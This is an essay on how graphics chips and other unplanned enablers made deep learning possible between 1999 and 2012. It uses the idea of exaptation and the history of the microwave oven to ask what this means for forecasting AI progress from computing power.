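# How foreseeable were the enablers of deep learning, and what this implies for compute forecasting

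## What exaptation means, and what it would take to foresee an enabler

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on many examples. It became the field's leading method after 2012, when the network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the deep learning era to around 2010–2012 and attributes it to the first use of graphics processing units (GPUs) for training. A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed it to draw images, and many of the customers played video games.

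Other things that deep learning needed had equally unrelated origins: photographs people had posted online, a website where strangers do small tasks for pay, and a method of differentiation from numerical analysis. Each was an enabler, meaning a technology, dataset or method without which a later advance would not have happened when it did. Whether anyone could have foreseen these enablers is partly a historical question, but it also matters to forecasters and lawmakers, because many AI forecasts and some laws use computing power to measure AI progress.

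### What training consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces another list, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". It does this in a series of layers. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, usually followed by a simple step such as replacing negative results with zero.

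Training is the search for good weights, starting from random ones. A computer runs an example through the network and measures how wrong the output is. It works out whether increasing or decreasing each weight slightly would reduce the error, then changes all the weights slightly in the directions that help. It repeats this with many more examples.

Almost all of this computation is matrix multiplication. If *x* is the list of inputs to a layer and *W* is the table of its weights, the weighted sums are the product *Wx*, where output *i* is *W*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … across row *i*. For a batch of examples, *x* becomes a table too, so the layer multiplies two tables. Calculating the corrections takes more matrix multiplications. The sums within a product don't depend on each other, so a machine with a thousand arithmetic units can work on a thousand of them at once.

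The unit for this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so one example takes about 2 million FLOP. The corrections take about 4 million more, which brings the total to 6 million. The training compute for ten passes through a million examples is then 6 million × 1 million × 10, or 6 × 10¹³ FLOP. A processor that sustains a billion FLOP per second (10⁹ FLOP/s) would need nearly seventeen hours, and one that sustains a trillion would need a minute.

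Price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. If the trillion-FLOP/s processor costs $1,000, it offers a billion FLOP/s per dollar. If an equally fast successor costs $500, price-performance has doubled, and a laboratory can double its training compute without spending more or training for longer.

### Feathers, skulls and magnetrons

An exaptation is a useful feature that evolved for another role, or for none, and was later co-opted for its present one. Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term in *Exaptation* because their colleagues were using "adaptation" to describe both how a feature came about and what it does now. They proposed to keep "adaptation" for features that natural selection built for their present role.

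Feathers are the standard example of exaptation. In a scenario that Gould and Vrba discuss but don't vouch for, feathers first evolved as insulation. Larger feathers on the arms then helped a small running animal catch insects, and were used for flight only later. Gould and Vrba wrote that a feathered running dinosaur, ancestral to birds, would show that early feathers were exaptations for flight. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly.

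Feathers already had one function when they acquired another, but some exaptations had no earlier function. The gaps between the unfused bones of a young mammal's skull, for example, are a by-product of the way skulls grow. They help the mammal through the birth canal, but Darwin noticed that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have the same gaps. Gould and Vrba thought that biologists had badly neglected such by-products, and said they would not have written the paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation.

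They used the word "preaptation" for a feature that could serve a new use but does not yet do so. Foreseeing an enabler means spotting a preaptation. An engineer can do this by taking a finished component and asking what else it might do, although nothing in evolution looks ahead in this way. Their paper's claim that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects" does not rule this out, because it is about where features come from. Selection for warmth, for example, did not favor features because they would later be useful for flight.

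Researchers who study technology adopted the term in the 2000s and 2010s. *Exaptation as source of creativity, innovation, and diversity* (Andriani and Cattani, 2016) lists microwave ovens, which "started life as radar magnetrons", alongside feathers. *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants* (Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing, 2016) cites Gutenberg's use of the wine press for printing, and coal tar, which gave rise to much of the early chemical industry. Coal tar is a fair counterpart to the skull gaps because it was a waste product of turning coal into coke and gas.

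Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing give exaptation two marks. One is a shift in function. The other, "to some extent", is that nobody anticipated the shift. The second mark is awkward here. If surprise belongs to the definition, then every exaptation is unforeseen and there is nothing left to investigate. It is better to keep the word for the change of function alone and to treat surprise as something to check case by case. *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution* (2020) draws a similar line between serendipity, a lucky accident, and exaptation, a shift in what something is for. (A stronger claim, which *Innovation beyond intention* (2024) repeats, is that nobody could list all the uses of a technology in advance. One can accept that and still think that people sometimes foresee a particular use.)

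### Four tests, and how the microwave oven does on them

A forecast of an enabler can be tested on at least the use, the date and the size of the effect. Someone may foresee the use but be thirty years out on the date, or get both right but expect a novelty when the technology is about to enter every home. A fourth test is whether anyone could have known beforehand that the forecaster was worth listening to, because a correct prediction doesn't help a planner if nobody had reason to believe it.

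The microwave oven is a good test case because the record is long and the outcome is clear. The American firm Raytheon made magnetrons, vacuum tubes that produce microwaves, for military radar. Raytheon built the first microwave oven in 1947 with the same tubes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Melted Chocolate to Microwave* (1999). In the popular story, Raytheon engineer Percy Spencer was standing near a working radar set when a chocolate bar melted in his pocket. The Library of Congress (2021) calls the discovery "entirely accidental".

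John Osepchuk, a Raytheon engineer, gives a different account in *A History of Microwave Heating Applications* (1984). He reports that three of Spencer's colleagues remembered a gradual process, with many people noticing warmth near the tubes and experimenting with popcorn. The tube makers also had a commercial motive, since their market had collapsed with the end of the war and they needed new customers. The date of the chocolate bar incident is also doubtful. IEEE Spectrum's *A History of the Microwave Oven* puts it in 1946, but Spencer filed the first patent on 8 October 1945.

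People had foreseen cooking with radio. On 4 May 1928, *Cooking by Radio*, in New Zealand's *Radio Record*, announced that radio was "destined soon to enter the kitchen" and described potatoes baked in fifty seconds by high-frequency current. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1933, Westinghouse engineers cooked steak between two metal plates wired to a short-wave transmitter. These devices passed current between electrodes and had no magnetron. In December 1944, before Spencer's patent, the New Zealand Listener's *Cook By Radio* promised the postwar housewife a "radio cooker", thanks to wartime work on short-wave radio. TIME's wartime article *Light on the Future* mentions that the US communications regulator was already planning to reserve frequencies for wireless cooking.

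Nearly everyone was wrong about when microwave cooking would become common. Enthusiasts expected it too early, some by decades. The 1928 article said "soon", and in 1940 McIntosh wrote in *Cooking by Radio Waves* that the day "does not seem far distant". The oven Raytheon began selling in 1947 cost about $5,000 and went to restaurants; the prototype weighed about 340 kilograms. Home models followed in 1955, at well over $1,000, and sold badly. In 1965 the electronics engineer E. W. Herold, in a careful survey of the future of electron tubes, judged that universal microwave cooking was still "a long way" off and might need a new kind of tube. Two years later Amana, a Raytheon subsidiary, released a countertop oven for $495, and sales grew rapidly.

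One forecast got the size of the home microwave market about right. In December 1966, when perhaps 10,000 American homes had a microwave oven, the trade magazine *Microwaves* published a forecast that home cooking could use two million tubes a year within ten years, roughly fifty times the whole market for such tubes at the time. By Osepchuk's figures, US sales exceeded one million ovens in 1975, and Japanese sales were about 1.5 million in 1974. Marsh (2022) adds in *Always Break Yolks* that Americans first bought more microwave ovens than gas ones in 1975.

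A sensible reader in 1966 may have had little reason to trust that forecast over others that proved wrong. Five months later the same magazine foresaw a $200 million industrial and commercial market for microwave heating, which stood at only $4 million in 1977. Deferring to the experts would not have helped either. Osepchuk writes that scientists after the war considered microwave heating unpromising, particularly for food, and cites a 1949 analysis which concluded that microwave frequencies would probably bring little advantage in heating plant tissue. Raytheon had by then been selling ovens for two years. Norman Moore, who ran the tube division of the electronics firm Litton, did predict the growth in home ovens in 1966, but he had also set up Litton's industrial heating business, which failed. Moore held that people who achieve anything have "more confidence than the facts would justify".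 That may well be true, but people who achieve nothing have it too, so an investor cannot use confidence to tell them apart.

The oven passes on use and, if one counts a single forecast made very late, on size, but it fails on date and on the forecaster. It also shows how much a technology can change after its reuse begins. In 1966 a magnetron for a home oven cost the manufacturer $360–400. Around 1980 it cost less than $25, and by then engineers had redesigned the tube for cooking. Gould and Vrba would call the redesign a secondary adaptation, like the changes to feathers once birds had begun to fly. Foreseeing that a radar tube could heat food was easier than foreseeing that its price would fall more than tenfold, and the first forecast did not imply the second.

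### Why hindsight misleads

The microwave oven is an example here because it succeeded. In the 1960s companies also tried using microwaves on potato chips, highway paint, paper, weeds and oysters. Frito-Lay was an early customer for a potato-chip dryer, but all the potato-chip dryers failed, some after the food caught fire. The heavily advertised industrial ventures on the American West Coast also failed, despite many millions of dollars of investment. In 1966 a Litton engineer suggested that microwaves might next be used to mine gold and demolish old buildings. Someone who predicted in 1960 that radar tubes would find a major civilian use would have been right, but could still have lost everything by investing in potato-chip dryers.

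This is survivorship bias, in which people draw lessons from the cases that lasted because those are the ones they hear about. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* notes that the habit is widespread enough to have produced a small literature attacking it. Hindsight bias makes matters worse, because once people know how something turned out, they tend to overrate how predictable it was.

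The old predictions of radio cooking suffer from both problems. People look them up today because microwave ovens exist. A wartime reader of TIME saw wireless cooking on the same page as germ-killing lamps for toothbrush racks and a 5,000-mile-an-hour train in a vacuum tube, and nothing marked cooking as the most likely to come true. The claims could also be extravagant. *Short Wave Craft Magazine, November 1933* quotes the cover article on the Westinghouse display, which called radio cooking probably the only basic advance in preparing food since the cavemen and described the "radio cocktail", a pleasant tipsiness from standing in the field.

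Someone who correctly predicted an extreme success may even deserve less trust than other forecasters. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a forecast can be a sign of poor judgment, supporting this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that this is because extreme outcomes are rare and people who overreact to signals are the most likely to predict them. Suppose one new device in a hundred ends up in every home. A forecaster who predicts success for all hundred will be right about the winner but wrong ninety-nine times, while one who predicts failure for all hundred will be wrong only about the winner. Judging either forecaster requires the whole list of their predictions, which is usually missing.

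### Accident or inevitability

On one reading, the enablers of deep learning were accidents. Nobody who designed a chip for games or put a holiday photograph online was trying to advance neural networks, so nobody could have planned these enablers or counted on them in a forecast. On this view, the fall in compute prices was partly luck, and it is hard to see why prices should keep falling at the same rate.

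On the other reading, someone was going to make parallel arithmetic cheap for one group of customers or another, and gamers happened to be the ones who paid for it. Training a neural network requires many multiplications and additions, most of which can run in parallel, and so do weather simulation, video processing and much engineering work. Once that arithmetic was cheap, people with other uses for it would have found it. If this is right, a forecaster can follow the price of the arithmetic and ignore where it comes from.

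These readings can mostly be reconciled, because an invention can be inevitable and still come from an unexpected source. They differ on timing. Westinghouse was already cooking steaks with short waves in 1933, so somebody would presumably have sold a microwave oven eventually, even without radar. Nobody knows whether that would have taken five more years or thirty, and that difference is most of what matters for a forecast.

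## How graphics chips came to train neural networks, 1999 to 2012

Raytheon could put a radar tube in an oven largely unchanged, but a graphics chip of 1999 was useless for training a neural network because a programmer couldn't give it a program to run. Graphics chips became usable for this over the next seven years. Chip makers made most of the changes to improve games, and Nvidia, the leading maker, added features for other customers only toward the end of that period.

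### From fixed circuits to small programs

A game describes a scene as thousands of triangles. For each frame, the graphics chip works out where every triangle falls on the screen, which pixels it covers and what color each pixel should be. Nvidia released the GeForce 256 in 1999, and Communications of the ACM lists it as the first chip called a GPU. It did all these calculations in fixed circuits, so a programmer could choose a texture (an image to paste onto a triangle, such as brick for a wall) and adjust the lighting, but couldn't supply a new formula.

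One pixel's color rarely depends on its neighbor's, so a graphics chip can calculate many pixels at once, and chipmakers could speed up games by adding arithmetic units. A central processing unit (CPU), a computer's main chip, uses much more of its area than a graphics chip does for storing recently used data and selecting the next instruction. This design suits a word processor, where each step depends on the one before.

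Around 2001, chip makers replaced some of the fixed circuits with circuits that ran short programs called shaders. Vertex shaders compute the position of each corner of a triangle, and pixel shaders compute the color of each pixel. Game studios wanted shaders for surfaces like water and skin, which a fixed set of options could not cover. *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (Peddie, 2026) describes shaders as researchers' first opportunity to use GPUs for anything but graphics. A pixel shader reads numbers from textures, multiplies and adds them, and writes the result as a color, but those numbers can also represent data unrelated to color.

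### A matrix product disguised as a picture

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, showed how to calculate a layer of a network this way. Their program stored the layer's weights, *W*, as one texture and a batch of inputs, *X*, as another, with one column of *X* for each example. It then had the card draw a screen-filling rectangle with one pixel for each number in the answer. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, the shader looked up row *i* of *W* and column *j* of *X*, multiplied them number by number, added the products and wrote the sum as the pixel's color. For a layer with 30 outputs and a batch of 1,000 examples, the picture would be 30 pixels by 1,000. The card could use that picture as a texture when it drew the next layer.

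Oh and Jung, of Soongsil University in Seoul, used the method to find text in images. Their network classified windows of 11 by 11 pixels by whether they contained text. It had 30 units in each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). The network ran about 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro than on a CPU that they don't identify. This speedup was for running a network they had already trained, which takes far less computation than training one.

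Their timings also show that the size of a speed-up depends on what is counted. Creating the textures took 88% of the card's time. If one counts only the arithmetic, the card was about 190 times faster.

David Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard had already described the idea in *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, a Microsoft patent application with a priority date of 9 December 2003, four weeks before Oh and Jung submitted their paper. Two groups on different continents arrived at the same idea within weeks of each other, so it was probably not hard to see once shaders existed.

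The Microsoft work went further because it covered training. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) explain that they used a games chip because building special hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster". They described earlier chips of this kind as expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years, and one of the three had seen several such projects fail. A high-end graphics card, by contrast, cost $200–500, and its successor would run the same program faster.

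They considered other learning methods, including decision trees and support vector machines, which were then more popular than neural networks. They rejected these methods for fetching too much data from memory for each calculation. Neural networks suited the card much better, as long as the weights stayed on it.

Their test network had one hidden layer and was trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images. With 1,000 hidden units, a GeForce 6800 Ultra graphics card trained it 3.3 times as fast as their own code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's tuned mathematics library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as good CPU code. With 200 hidden units, the Pentium was faster than the card.

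The card was designed for games, which made training harder in several ways. The shader for one pixel couldn't pass a running total to the next, so long sums took several rounds of drawing, and training needed about twenty different shaders. Data also traveled to the card much faster than it came back, since a game sends its finished picture to the monitor, not the processor.

The worst problem was precision. ATI's Radeon X800 trained the network seven times as fast as the Pentium, but the trained network made about twice as many errors. The card kept 16 binary digits of precision for each number, which distinguishes values about one part in 65,000 apart. That is enough for screen colors, but many corrections in training are smaller than that relative to the weight, so rounding erases them. Nvidia's card used 32-bit numbers and matched the Pentium's accuracy.

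A year later Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard, also of Microsoft, moved a convolutional network onto a graphics card. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and uses the same weights at every position. The network therefore needs fewer weights, but it requires many small multiplications, which computers handle inefficiently. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), they copied each patch of the image into a row of a large table so that they could compute a whole layer as one matrix product. The copies take up memory, but the product runs quickly. An example network had 133,780 weights, according to OpenGenus's summary of the paper.

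The rearrangement, together with a standard library for matrix arithmetic, made the CPU code 2.4–3.0 times faster. A version written in pixel shaders was 3.1–4.1 times faster than the original code, so the graphics card was perhaps a third faster than the improved CPU code. A reader of these papers in 2006 could have learned that graphics cards could train neural networks, but would have found little sign of how much that would matter.

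### Brook and CUDA

Programmers disliked having to describe their calculations as pictures. In 2004 Buck, then at Stanford, and several colleagues released Brook, a programming language that hid the graphics operations from the programmer. KubeDojo's *Chapter 41* explains its two main ideas: a stream is a collection of data, and a kernel is a small program that runs on every item in it. Brook translated streams into textures and kernels into shaders, but it didn't change the chip, so the chip's limits remained. By 2005 Buck had moved to Nvidia.

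In November 2006 Nvidia launched the GeForce 8800 GTX and CUDA, a platform that let people program the chip in a version of C. The chip also replaced the separate vertex and pixel shader units of earlier chips with a single pool of 128 processors that could do either job. Peddie describes both changes in *Part III* of a history of AI hardware. The single pool helped games, because a scene with many triangles and few visible pixels no longer left part of the chip idle. It also made the chip better suited to general computing, as El Zein, McCreath and colleagues noted in an early test of CUDA for machine learning. Storing 32-bit results in textures also became efficient around this time, which Gauntt (2010) dates to the GeForce 8 series.

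CUDA was for computing other than graphics. It let groups of threads (copies of a kernel running side by side) share a small, fast memory and wait for one another. This meant threads could add up a long sum together, which pixel shaders could not do. In 2007 Nvidia also began selling the Tesla C870, a card for numerical work that had no monitor port.

These features were secondary adaptations, like the redesign of the magnetron for cooking. But Nvidia intended them for customers working on problems such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks. Deep learning researchers therefore used a games chip that Nvidia had already partly adapted for science. This was still exaptation, but the new use was closer to the old one than the usual story of gamers and AI suggests.

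### Larger networks, 2009 to 2012

With CUDA, researchers could try networks that had been too slow to train. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, worked on deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabeled data one layer at a time. They wanted networks with 100 million weights, while the published examples they list had fewer than 4 million.

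"Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors" (2009) compared an Nvidia GTX 280, which had 240 processors, with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running one of the best matrix libraries available. The card was 12.9 times faster for a layer with about 590,000 weights and 72.6 times faster for one with 45 million. On the larger layer, it processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took a day and a half. The card was about ten times faster for networks in which each unit saw only a patch of the image, because the matrices were smaller. A four-layer network of nearly 100 million weights took around a day to train instead of several weeks.

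At the Swiss institute IDSIA, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether plain networks needed anything more than size and long training. Every unit in a layer connected to every unit in the next, and they used no convolution or unlabeled data. They stretched and rotated the MNIST training digits anew for each pass, so images rarely repeated. Their best network, with 12.1 million weights, misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.39% for the best result published until then.

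Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. The card ran the main calculations 40 times faster than the computer's 2.66 GHz quad-core CPU, so training on the CPU would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that others had dismissed deep, plain networks partly because nobody had trained them for long enough.

The group then turned to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011) reported that GTX 480 and GTX 580 cards ran them 10 to 60 times faster than compiler-optimized code on a Core i7-920. For one very large network, a pass through the training images took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU. The group set records on three image collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, where the error was 19.5%. Later that year, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee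 of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a general GPU speed-up of more than 50 times.

Convolutional networks trained on GPUs had already set records by 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on a much harder problem, sorting photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. It was split across two GTX 580 cards because one had too little memory, and it trained for five to six days. The usual score in the ImageNet contest is top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label is missing from a network's five best guesses. AlexNet's was 15.3%, more than 10 percentage points below the runner-up's.

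Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out that AlexNet differed little in structure from the networks Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting. LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet.

*Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) reproduces measurements by the programmer Yangqing Jia for a network of AlexNet's design. The layers that consist of matrix products took 95% of the running time on a GPU and 89% on a CPU. If a graphics card took over only those layers, the CPU would still have to do the work that took the other 11% of its time, so the network could run at most about nine times faster, however fast the card was. To gain more than that, programmers had to put the whole network on the card.

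A company with enough money could do without graphics cards. In the same year, a team at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images, using 1,000 ordinary machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). The training took three days. A university group was very unlikely to have access to that many machines, but it could buy two gaming cards.

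### Were the cards a hundred times faster?

Enthusiasts often credited GPUs with a hundredfold advantage or more. Understanding AI, for example, says the two GTX 580s trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than a CPU could have. We can check this with the arithmetic for a single layer. One of AlexNet's layers had 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. At two FLOP per weight for each example, a layer of that size needs 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 128, or about 4.3 billion FLOP, for a batch of 128 examples.

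The GTX 580 came out in November 2010. Each of its 512 arithmetic units could do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, at 1.54 billion cycles per second. Its peak rate was 512 × 2 × 1.54 billion, or about 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Intel's Core i7-960, on sale the same year, had four cores running at 3.2 billion cycles per second. Each core could do four multiplications and four additions per cycle, but only with vector instructions, which act on four numbers at once. With them, the chip's peak rate was about 102 billion FLOP/s.

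| Hardware in use | Peak rate (billion FLOP/s) | Time for the layer | GTX 580's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 1,581 | 2.7 ms | – |
| Core i7-960, four cores, vector instructions | 102 | 42 ms | 15 times |
| Core i7-960, one core, vector instructions | 26 | 168 ms | 62 times |
| Core i7-960, one core, no vector instructions | 6.4 | 671 ms | 247 times |

The GPU has a hundredfold advantage only in the last row, where fifteen-sixteenths of the CPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused. When the CPUs were used well, one card was worth about fifteen of them. Neither chip reaches its peak in practice. A researcher at the Chinese company Baidu told Communications of the ACM that the company's GPUs ran at 40–50% of peak when training, and considered that very good.

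When batches are small, memory bandwidth can limit speed more than arithmetic does. With a batch of one example, the layer needs only 34 million FLOP, which the GTX 580 could do in about 0.02 ms. But the card must first fetch all 16.8 million weights, or 67 megabytes, from memory, which takes 0.35 ms at its 192 gigabytes per second. The Core i7-960, at about 26 gigabytes per second, needs 2.6 ms. The card is still seven or eight times faster, but nearly all its arithmetic units are idle for lack of data. This is one reason researchers process examples in batches.

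One of the speedups that Raina and colleagues report looks too large beside these figures. By the same count, their GTX 280 could do at most 12 times as much arithmetic per second as their dual-core CPU, or 18 times on a more generous count. That fits their speedups of 13 and 16 for smaller networks, but not their speedup of 70 for a larger one. They attribute the 70 to large matrices, which give the card more to do in parallel. In their timings, though, most of the jump to 70 comes from the CPU slowing down, which the paper doesn't explain. Between their second and third networks, the number of weights grew 9-fold, the card's time grew 7-fold, and the CPU's time grew 31-fold. Had the CPU's time grown only in proportion to the weights, the card's advantage would have been about 19.

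(Another figure in the same paper cannot be right. They report that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 ms, of which the calculation itself was 0.5%. That would mean 2 billion FLOP in a tenth of a millisecond, more than twenty times what the card could do. Perhaps their timer stopped when the CPU had handed over the task rather than when the card had finished it.)

In June 2010, Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel, which had a commercial interest in how graphics chips compared with CPUs, published *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*. They compared a GTX 280 graphics card with a Core i7-960 CPU on a set of highly parallel calculations, each tuned for both kinds of chip. The card was only 2.5 times as fast on average.

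Nvidia was delighted that Intel had published a paper in which an Nvidia card outperformed Intel's processor. In a reply reproduced in DVHardware's *Intel*, Nvidia pointed out that its card, a previous-generation model, had been up to 14 times faster in Intel's own results. An Intel spokesman complained in Computerworld's *Battle lines drawn over parallel processing* that Nvidia had taken a small part of the paper out of context. Like Nvidia, the blogger mrb raised the card's age, objecting in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that Intel had compared a two-year-old card with a recent processor.

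The objection about the card's age is fair, but a newer card would still have fallen far short of a hundredfold speedup. The GTX 580 had about 2.5 times the peak rate of the GTX 280, and Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran 2–3 times faster on a GTX 480 than on a GTX 285. If all of Intel's test programs had gained that much, the GPU's average speedup would have risen from 2.5 to around 6. Nvidia also suspected that Intel had not optimized the code it ran on the card, but that complaint looks weak because Lee and colleagues describe tuning the code for both chips. A better criticism is that their average covers many kinds of calculation, some of which suit a GPU much less well than a neural network does.

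For neural networks, one card was probably 5 to 20 times as fast as a CPU running code that a skilled programmer had fully optimized. Researchers who reported speedups of 40 or 60 times may have been right about their own experience, since few of them would have spent months tuning CPU code. They were comparing their existing CPU program with the GPU program they could now write. Part of the speedup they reported therefore came from software, and measures of progress in FLOP per dollar should exclude that part.

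Even the smaller factor made a large difference to AlexNet. Two GTX 580s had about 31 times the peak rate of one Core i7-960, so a training run of five and a half days would have taken about 170 days on the CPU, and researchers need many runs to find a design that works. The Toronto group could have bought thirty computers instead, but Cireşan and colleagues had found that communication delays between machines made it hard to split this kind of training across a cluster. If CPU speeds doubled every two years, the group would have had to wait nearly eight years for CPUs to become fifteen times faster. This is a crude estimate of how much time graphics cards saved a small laboratory, and they clearly saved Google much less.

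### Chips designed for neural networks

Until the mid-2010s, people who trained neural networks used the arithmetic that chip makers had provided for games and science. In 2016 Google announced a chip designed for neural networks, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which was built around a large grid of multipliers for matrix products. The first version could only run trained networks, and a version that could also train them followed in 2017.

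Nvidia added special circuits called tensor cores to its GPUs in the same year. Its V100 had 640 of them. Each multiplies two 4-by-4 tables of numbers and adds the result to a third, doing all 64 multiplications and 64 additions in one clock cycle. Tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers, which are even shorter than those that spoiled training on the Radeon X800, but add up the products in 32 bits so that small contributions are not lost.

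Peddie gives the V100's peak rate with tensor cores as 125 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate the 4,096-by-4,096 layer takes 0.034 ms, about one-eightieth of the time it takes on a GTX 580. The V100's ordinary circuits reached 15.7 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. So over seven years, general improvement in the chips made them ten times faster, and circuits made for neural networks added a further factor of eight. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the trend in ordinary GPU arithmetic would have predicted only the factor of ten.

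Intel also tried to adapt a graphics chip for AI, but failed. It designed a chip called Larrabee for games, canceled it before launch, and turned the design into Xeon Phi, a line of processors for scientific computing that first shipped in 2012. Intel released a version for deep learning in 2017. By then the main neural network software was written primarily for CUDA, with little attention to other systems, and Intel discontinued the line in 2020. Xeon Phi came from a graphics design and could do plenty of arithmetic in parallel, so those two traits were not enough to make a chip an enabler of deep learning.

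Other makers have since dropped graphics hardware from their chips for neural networks. AMD's MI100, released in 2020, descends from its graphics chips but has no circuits for drawing. Nvidia has also added hardware developed for neural networks to its gaming cards. Since 2018 these have included tensor cores, which games use to turn low-resolution frames into sharper ones.

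## What chip makers, investors and AI researchers expected of graphics chips

When Nvidia launched CUDA in November 2006, it already employed Ian Buck, who had co-written one of the first papers on training neural networks with a graphics card. Nvidia nevertheless told investors about other uses for CUDA until 2014, more than a year after AlexNet's win.

### The markets Nvidia named

In February 2007 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors to expect a "GPU Computing" era, in a statement that TechPowerUp reposted. Slides for a conference keynote by Nvidia (2008) give some idea of what he meant. They cited 100 million CUDA-capable GPUs and listed the fields of oil and gas, finance, medicine, biophysics, audio, video and imaging.

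Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2009), an annual filing that describes the company's business, lists the uses for CUDA as simulating molecules, processing images, reconstructing medical scans and modeling financial risk. By then Nvidia counted more than 25,000 CUDA developers, and the customers it named included Chevron and "even General Mills", the breakfast cereal maker. Nvidia (2011) promoted Tesla, its line of cards for numerical work, for use in climate modeling, space exploration and computational biology.

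Huang came closest to the right answer in April 2012, six months before AlexNet. In his letter to shareholders in Nvidia's *2012 Annual Review* (2012), he wrote that supercomputing centers had adopted GPUs early and that "data centers for consumer cloud services will come next". Such data centers did become Nvidia's most important customers, but Huang seems to have wrongly expected them to want GPUs for graphics. He ended the letter by saying that GPUs would soon help them "deliver rich graphics".

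In his first letter after AlexNet, in Nvidia's *2013 Annual Review* (2013), Huang wrote that GPUs could now simulate fluids and help to discover drugs, but he still didn't mention machine learning. In March 2014 Nvidia added "big data analytics" to the uses listed in its *Form 10-K* (2014). A month later, in Nvidia's *2014 Annual Review* (2014), Huang wrote that machine learning, "an exciting new field", had emerged that year and could "potentially require millions of our GPUs". The following spring, Nvidia listed deep learning first among the uses for Tesla in its *Form 10-K* (2015).

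Machine learning was still a tiny business for Nvidia when Huang wrote that. Supercomputing and data centers brought in nearly $200 million of the company's roughly $4.1 billion in revenue in the year to January 2014. In slides from later in 2014, Nvidia (2014) estimated that consumer web companies, the likeliest buyers for deep learning, made up 6% of the market for Tesla cards. That would be $12 million at most, or about 0.3% of the company's revenue. The true figure may have been higher, because many researchers, including the Toronto group, bought gaming cards, and their purchases would look the same as gamers' in a sales report.

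These filings also lag behind what people inside a company believe. Nvidia's list of uses for CUDA in March 2015 repeats much of the wording from March 2009. Buck knew in 2005 that a graphics card could train a neural network, and other employees may have had high hopes for the idea years before it appeared in a filing. The filings do show that Nvidia had no market for training neural networks that it thought worth describing to investors.

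According to Understanding AI, Huang argued that the mere existence of CUDA would enlarge the market for supercomputing. He was betting that cheap parallel arithmetic would attract customers, and he left them to work out how to use it. That bet paid off enormously, but it was one of several. In 2012 Huang wrote much more about phones and tablets. Revenue from Nvidia's mobile chips had just grown by more than 400 percent, to $360 million, and the company had bought a maker of phone modems for $352 million. A shareholder who trusted Huang's judgment then would have expected the company's future to be in phones, but by 2014 he was reporting that the mobile-chip business had shrunk.

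### Investors, and a free card

Stephen Witt writes in the New Yorker that Wall Street "reacted with dismay" to CUDA (quoted in Understanding AI). By the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen 70%. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, and board members worried that the low share price would attract corporate raiders. The podcast host Ben Gilbert told Witt that Nvidia was spending many billions on "an obscure corner of academic and scientific computing".

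The spending was a reasonable worry, but Nvidia's share price is poor evidence of what investors thought of CUDA. The shares rose in 2007, CUDA's first full year. They fell in 2008, but that year a financial crisis also took about 40% off the Nasdaq index. Nvidia's revenue fell 5% in the quarter to July, according to a company release on TechPowerUp, and during the year its share of the market for separate laptop graphics chips dropped from 75% to 63%. Some of the fall in the share price may still have been about CUDA, but nobody can say how much.

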